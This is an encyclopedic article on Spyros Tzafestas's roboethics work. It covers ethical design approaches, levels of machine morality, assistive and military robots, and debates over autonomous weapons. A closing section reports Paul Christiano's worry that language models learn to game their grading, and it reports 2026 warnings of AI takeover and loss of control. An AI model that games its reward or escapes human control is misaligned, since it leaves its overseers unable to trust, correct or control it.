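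Rafael Capurro, a philosopher who specializes in the ethics of technology, included the book in *The Quest for Roboethics* (2011), a survey of the field that he kept updating until July 2020. He gave its title and table of contents under recent research, without comment.

The later papers also found readers. By the journal's count, the 2018 review has been cited 38 times, third in the special issue after Pagallo's paper with 67 and Tavani's with 42. An article in the National Law Review relies on his work on the internet of things for a comparison of law and ethics, and calls it "great work". Readers seem to have valued both because Tzafestas collected and explained a large body of material, as he set out to do.

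### Whether it was a turn

Tzafestas's books shifted toward ethics more abruptly than his papers did. His 2013 textbook on mobile robots was technical, whereas the books he published between 2015 and 2018 deal mostly with social, philosophical and ethical questions. But he was still publishing on fault detection in 2016, and his survey of mobile robot control appeared in JINT in July 2018, a month after the review on roboethics.

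The chapter of *Roboethics* on assistive robots also covers wheelchairs and other mobility aids, which Tzafestas had worked on in the 1990s. How much control to give the chair was a design problem in SENARIO, and in the book he asks what designers and carers owe to the person sitting in it.

Retirement probably helped, since every book in the table dates from after he retired in 2006. Roboethics also grew in those years, which gave him an established field to write about. Both explanations fit the dates, but neither comes from Tzafestas himself.

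## What Tzafestas argues about robots and morality

Much of Tzafestas's writing on robot ethics reports other people's positions. His own claims take up only a few pages, mainly in the first chapter of *Roboethics* and the second section of the 2018 review. He argues that preventing harm comes before settling the moral status of robots, and that ethics should judge people and robots together. He also argues that a robot with more autonomy needs more moral sensitivity, but doubts that anyone can describe ethics precisely enough to program all of it.

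Tzafestas takes the framework for these claims from others, whom he credits. Veruggio wanted roboethics to encourage robotics that benefits people and to help prevent its misuse. The philosopher Peter Asaro posed the field's three basic questions, which are how humans can act ethically through robots, how to design robots that act ethically, and how to explain the ethical relationships between humans and robots. Wallach and Allen described the main ways to build a moral machine and the levels of morality it might reach.

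### Harm and the whole system

Tzafestas wrote in the review that the primary concern of roboethics is to make sure that robots do no harm, and that the moral status of robots, human dilemmas and ethical theory are secondary. He reasoned that more intelligent and autonomous robots will need more advanced safety controls. He added that the dangers are no different from those of factories, chemical processes or weapons.

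A safety engineer would rank the problems this way, and the ranking is practical because a hospital must decide how a surgical robot should stop in an emergency, whether or not philosophers agree about machine consciousness. But the ranking assumes that only people can be harmed. If a robot could suffer, switching it off might harm it, and its moral status would matter from the start.

On whether robots should have rights, Tzafestas mostly quoted others. The roboticist Ray Jarvis would extend rights to a machine that could feel pain or understand that it was a slave. The ethicist Simon Longstaff thought altruism was what made people human and doubted that anyone could program it. Tzafestas himself said only that present-day robots "may not deserve" rights.

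His second claim draws more directly on control engineering. He argued that humans and robots form one sociotechnical system, so checking the conduct of each person and each robot separately is not enough. For example, a wheelchair might give a correct warning that its user cannot hear, while the user reasonably assumes that the chair will brake. The two are then unsafe together even though neither has done anything wrong. Asaro had likewise wanted robot ethics to cover the ethics built into robots, the ethics of their designers and users, and the ethics of their use.

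### Autonomy and the limits of programming

In *Roboethics*, Tzafestas quotes a definition on which people are autonomous when they live by their own reasons and motives. He argued that the word applies to robots only as a metaphor. A robot's autonomy is partial and exists only relative to its goals and tasks. For instance, a robot vacuum cleaner chooses its route but not whether to clean. Its designers may be unable to predict the route, but he insisted that such unpredictability does not make a machine an independent agent.

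Tzafestas argued that more autonomous robots need more "ethical sensitivity", because they will meet more situations in which their choices affect someone. He also called it "very difficult (if not impossible)" to describe ethics precisely enough to embed it fully in a robot. Together, these claims imply that designers will have the most difficulty giving moral judgement to the robots that most need it.

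Tzafestas did not explain the difficulty there, but Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, did in a chapter of *Perspectives on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), a collection from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Ethical rules are abstract, their conditions are open to interpretation, and the actions they require are often vague. They also conflict in particular cases, often with no clear way to decide which should take priority.

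In *Autonomous Military Robotics* (2008), Lin, Abney and Bekey argued that most robots would work in narrow domains for the foreseeable future, so designers could start with the rules relevant to each domain. This fits Tzafestas's view that a robot is autonomous only in relation to a task, since such a robot may need only the ethical rules for that task.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches

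In the top-down approach, designers choose an ethical theory or set of rules and program the robot to follow it. The rules may state duties, as in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which, in order of priority, forbid a robot to harm people, require it to obey them, and require it to protect itself. Tzafestas also reported a stricter standard from the logician Selmer Bringsjord, under which a robot must be able to prove that each action is permissible and explain the proof in ordinary English.

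Designers can instead program the robot to judge actions by their consequences. The robot must then describe its situation, produce alternative actions, predict the outcome of each and rate how good it would be. Tzafestas pointed out that somebody still has to define "good" and choose what the robot should maximize.

In control engineering, "top-down" also means breaking a task into simpler subtasks and arranging them in a hierarchy. A delivery robot's task might divide into planning a route, following it and avoiding obstacles. Tzafestas wanted robots to combine both top-down approaches. For the delivery robot, a general duty not to injure people would become a speed limit in the route follower and a minimum distance in the obstacle avoider. Lin and colleagues had distinguished the two senses and combined them ten years earlier, crediting Wallach and Allen for much of their discussion.

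In the bottom-up approach, a robot learns moral behaviour from experience. Designers might reward it for praiseworthy conduct and let it discover what earns the reward. Tzafestas compared this to the way children develop a conscience.

He concluded that a robot that learns ethics needs a hybrid of fixed rules and learning. He argued briefly that no single theory can cover every situation in a changing world. Asimov's stories illustrate the point, since his robots reach deadlock when two people give conflicting orders. Learning can deal with cases the rules don't cover, but the robot may not learn the intended lesson. A hybrid could use fixed rules to prevent the worst outcomes and learning for the rest, although designers would still have to decide which takes priority when they conflict.

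### The three minimum abilities

Tzafestas set out three things that an ethical robot needs at minimum:

1. the ability to predict the results of its own actions or inaction
2. a set of ethical rules for evaluating each possible action and its consequences
3. a mechanism for selecting the most ethical action

He gave no source for the list, but the roboticist Alan Winfield had described a similar design in Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013). Winfield's robot would generate possible actions, test them in an internal model and block the unsafe ones. *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) presented a related system, an "Ethical Layer" added to an existing robot controller.

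In this illustrative example, which does not come from Tzafestas, a user steers a powered wheelchair at 0.8 metres per second towards the top of a staircase 2 metres away. The chair can intervene, as in SENARIO's semi-autonomous mode. Its brakes slow it by 0.5 metres per second every second, so it needs 0.64 metres to stop. It has two rules: prevent serious injury, and otherwise follow the user's steering. These reflect advice in the review that safety is "of the greatest importance" and that assistive devices should respect the user's freedom.

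| Possible action | Predicted result if the user does not turn | Prevents a fall? | Respects the user's steering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Reaches the stairs in 2.5 seconds | No | Yes |
| Brake at once | Stops 1.36 metres from the stairs | Yes | No |
| Warn now and brake 1 metre from the stairs | Stops 0.36 metres from the stairs | Yes | For 1.25 seconds |

The third action is best under these rules, because it prevents the fall and gives the user time to turn. But each ability can fail:

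- **Prediction.** A wet floor could double the stopping distance, and the chair would go over the edge. The chair also has to predict the user, who may be about to turn into a lift beside the stairs.
- **Rules.** If the building is on fire and a rescuer is waiting at the top of the stairs, stopping short could be the more dangerous choice. The rule against injury still applies, but the chair would have to know about the fire to apply it properly.
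- **Selection.** Suppose the chair judges that there is a 5 per cent chance that the user has not seen the stairs. Braking every time would make the chair maddening to use, and never braking would eventually injure someone. The two rules do not say where the threshold should be.

The list also leaves out two earlier steps, detecting the staircase and generating possible actions. An ultrasonic sensor that points straight ahead may receive no echo from a descending staircase and register a clear path, so the chair would base its decision on false information even if its reasoning were sound. Tzafestas's requirements for a robot that judges actions by their consequences include both steps, so the "minimum" list is too short by his own standard.

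### Operational, functional and full morality

The three levels of morality that Tzafestas took from Wallach and Allen differ in how much of the moral judgement the robot does itself. In the review he defined them as follows:

- **Operational morality:** responsibility lies entirely with the robot's designer and user.
- **Functional morality:** the robot can make moral judgements without top-down instructions from humans, and its designers can no longer predict its actions and their consequences.
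- **Full morality:** the robot is so intelligent that it chooses its actions fully autonomously and is fully responsible for them.

A wheelchair that always stops a metre from a drop has operational morality, because its designers foresaw the situation and chose its response in advance. One that weighs the risk of a fall against the user's freedom comes closer to functional morality, while full morality remains hypothetical.

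The review defines functional morality more narrowly than Lin and colleagues, who required only that a machine be able to assess and respond to moral considerations. In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen likewise focused on agents that adjust their behaviour to account for the harms it may cause and the duties it may neglect, which does not require consciousness. Under either account, a robot that applies programmed rules with some judgement could qualify.

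Tzafestas was not consistent about this. In *Roboethics*, he placed robots that follow Asimov's laws at the functional level, although those laws are top-down instructions from humans. The broader definition is more useful because it classifies a robot by what it can do, regardless of how it came to do it.

The book reports Marino and Tamburini's argument that roboticists remain partly responsible for what a learning robot does, even when its behavior is unpredictable and they lack full control over it.

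### Medical, assistive and social robots

Tzafestas started his discussion of medical robots from existing medical ethics, which holds that patients may refuse treatment, doctors should benefit and not harm them, scarce resources should be distributed fairly, and patients are entitled to truth and dignity. Fairness is a particular concern in robotic surgery because it is expensive. He asked whether it was ethical to impose that cost on patients or health systems if the benefit was marginal.

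Tzafestas warned that carers should not use assistive robots for things a person can still do unaided, because this will probably make the disability worse. A wheelchair that prevents every fall could therefore still harm someone who can walk short distances.

Social robots mainly affect feelings and relationships. A person with dementia may become attached to a robot and be distressed when it goes away for repair. A robot therapist has some authority over a patient, so if a patient in pain wants to stop an exercise, the robot should accept that, as a human therapist would. Tzafestas wanted such robots to add to human care and never replace it. He quoted Arkin's view that a robot can make people believe it cares about them when it doesn't care about anything.

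His main question about driverless cars was who is liable for a crash when no human is driving. On cyborgs, he followed the view that repairs and physical enhancements matter less than changes to a person's mind or consciousness.

### Autonomous weapons

Tzafestas argued that military robots, especially those that can kill autonomously, raise the most crucial ethical concerns in robotics. He judged them by just war theory, which sets conditions for starting, fighting and ending a war. Its most relevant rules here are discrimination, which forbids attacks on civilians, and proportionality, which forbids civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military gain. He thought the robots of 2018 were far from being able to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones by sight.

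Both the book and the review list three arguments against such weapons:

1. **The laws of war cannot be programmed.** At the least, it is a very difficult task for the present and the future.
2. **Humans leave the firing decision.** Removing them is wrong in itself, however well the machine performs.
3. **War becomes easier to start.** Leaders have less reason to avoid war if it puts fewer soldiers and civilians at risk.

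The arguments come from other writers. The review's wording closely follows *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by the law professors Anderson and Waxman, whom the book's war chapter cites. They listed these objections, along with a fourth about accountability, to reject them, but the review leaves out their replies.

Anderson and Waxman answered the first objection by saying that nobody can know what machines will never do, and that early weapons could follow simple rules, such as holding fire if any human is near the target. They regarded the second as a principle that people either accept or reject, but expected society to hand machines more life-and-death tasks, such as driving and surgery, as the machines prove safer. They answered the third by arguing that refusing safer weapons in order to deter leaders from going to war would use soldiers and civilians as hostages. This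 is a serious moral point, but it does not show that safer weapons would reduce the total harm, since many less destructive wars could kill more people than a few terrible ones.

Arkin defends these weapons by arguing that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He gave six reasons in the UNODA collection. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. It could have better sensors and combine more information faster. It would not act out of fear or anger, or ignore evidence that contradicts its expectations. That human failing may have contributed to an American warship shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot could also report violations by the soldiers around it.

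Arkin had designed a prototype "ethical governor" to enforce this. It permits an attack only if a human commander has obligated the robot to carry it out and the attack breaks no prohibition derived from the laws of war. This partly answers the second objection, because a human still sets the mission, though without approving each shot. But the governor depends on correct information about who is a civilian, and Tzafestas found that robots lacked the ability to determine this. Arkin wrote in 2017 that battlefield use of such technology was probably "a decade or two away".

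Tzafestas did not clearly say whether autonomous weapons are ever acceptable. He wrote that designers of any such weapon should respect proportionality, which makes sense only if some of these weapons might be acceptable.

Governments have not settled the question either. UN talks ended on 21 November 2026 with a pledge to hold more talks aimed at developing new rules within two years, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described the outcome as more talks with no firm commitment.

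### Predictions and present AI

In the review's section on future prospects, Tzafestas described the robots of the time as narrow, meaning they could do specific tasks but not extend their own abilities. He wrote that robots were expected to compete with humans in all activities by 2040 and to surpass them soon afterwards, but gave no source for the date. He also reported the roboticist Hans Moravec's prediction that machines would have consciousness, conscience and emotions, and the view of several unnamed robotics scientists that creativity would still set humans apart.

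AI software has since advanced faster than robot bodies. A single language model can now write programs, prove new theorems and discuss a moral dilemma, so "narrow" no longer describes the best systems. The new proofs also cast doubt on creativity as a dividing line.

Language models learn their conduct largely through training, first on vast amounts of text, then on examples and feedback on their answers. Developers also write principles, which they mostly use to guide the training or include in the model's instructions. The result is a hybrid of rules and learning, as Tzafestas recommended, but it relies much more on learning than his account of programmed rules would suggest.

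His doubt about specifying ethics also looks sound, although training has partly bypassed the problem. A model can usually recognise a cruel remark without a programmed definition of cruelty. But nobody can inspect the model and read the rules it has learned. It can generate an explanation of a decision in ordinary English, but this is not the proof Bringsjord wanted and may not describe how the model reached the decision.

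The three abilities are still a useful test. Language models can often predict the results of an action and judge them by a stated rule, but this does not ensure that they will act on that judgment. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, worries that training rewards models more for high scores than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. That would be a failure of bottom-up learning, because the model would learn what earns the reward instead of what the reward was meant to encourage.

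At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said there that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it.

The review gives more space to the opposite view, which Tzafestas attributed to Roger K. Moore. Robots will not take over the world, on this view, and the real problem is people who pretend that robots are responsible for themselves. Robots belong to the people, companies and governments that build and own them, and whoever operates a robot is responsible for what it does. (The attribution may be a mistake. The review's reference leads to a web page at the University of Bath whose address contains the initials of Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist there at the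 time who has long argued for this position.)

The point about responsibility can be right even if the denial of a takeover is wrong. A company can be responsible for a system it cannot control, and holding it responsible afterwards would not restore control. Tzafestas also mentioned the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that an ultra-intelligent machine could design still better machines and far surpass human intelligence. He did not side with either Good or Moore, but his list of topics for future roboethics begins with making sure humans will be able to control robots.
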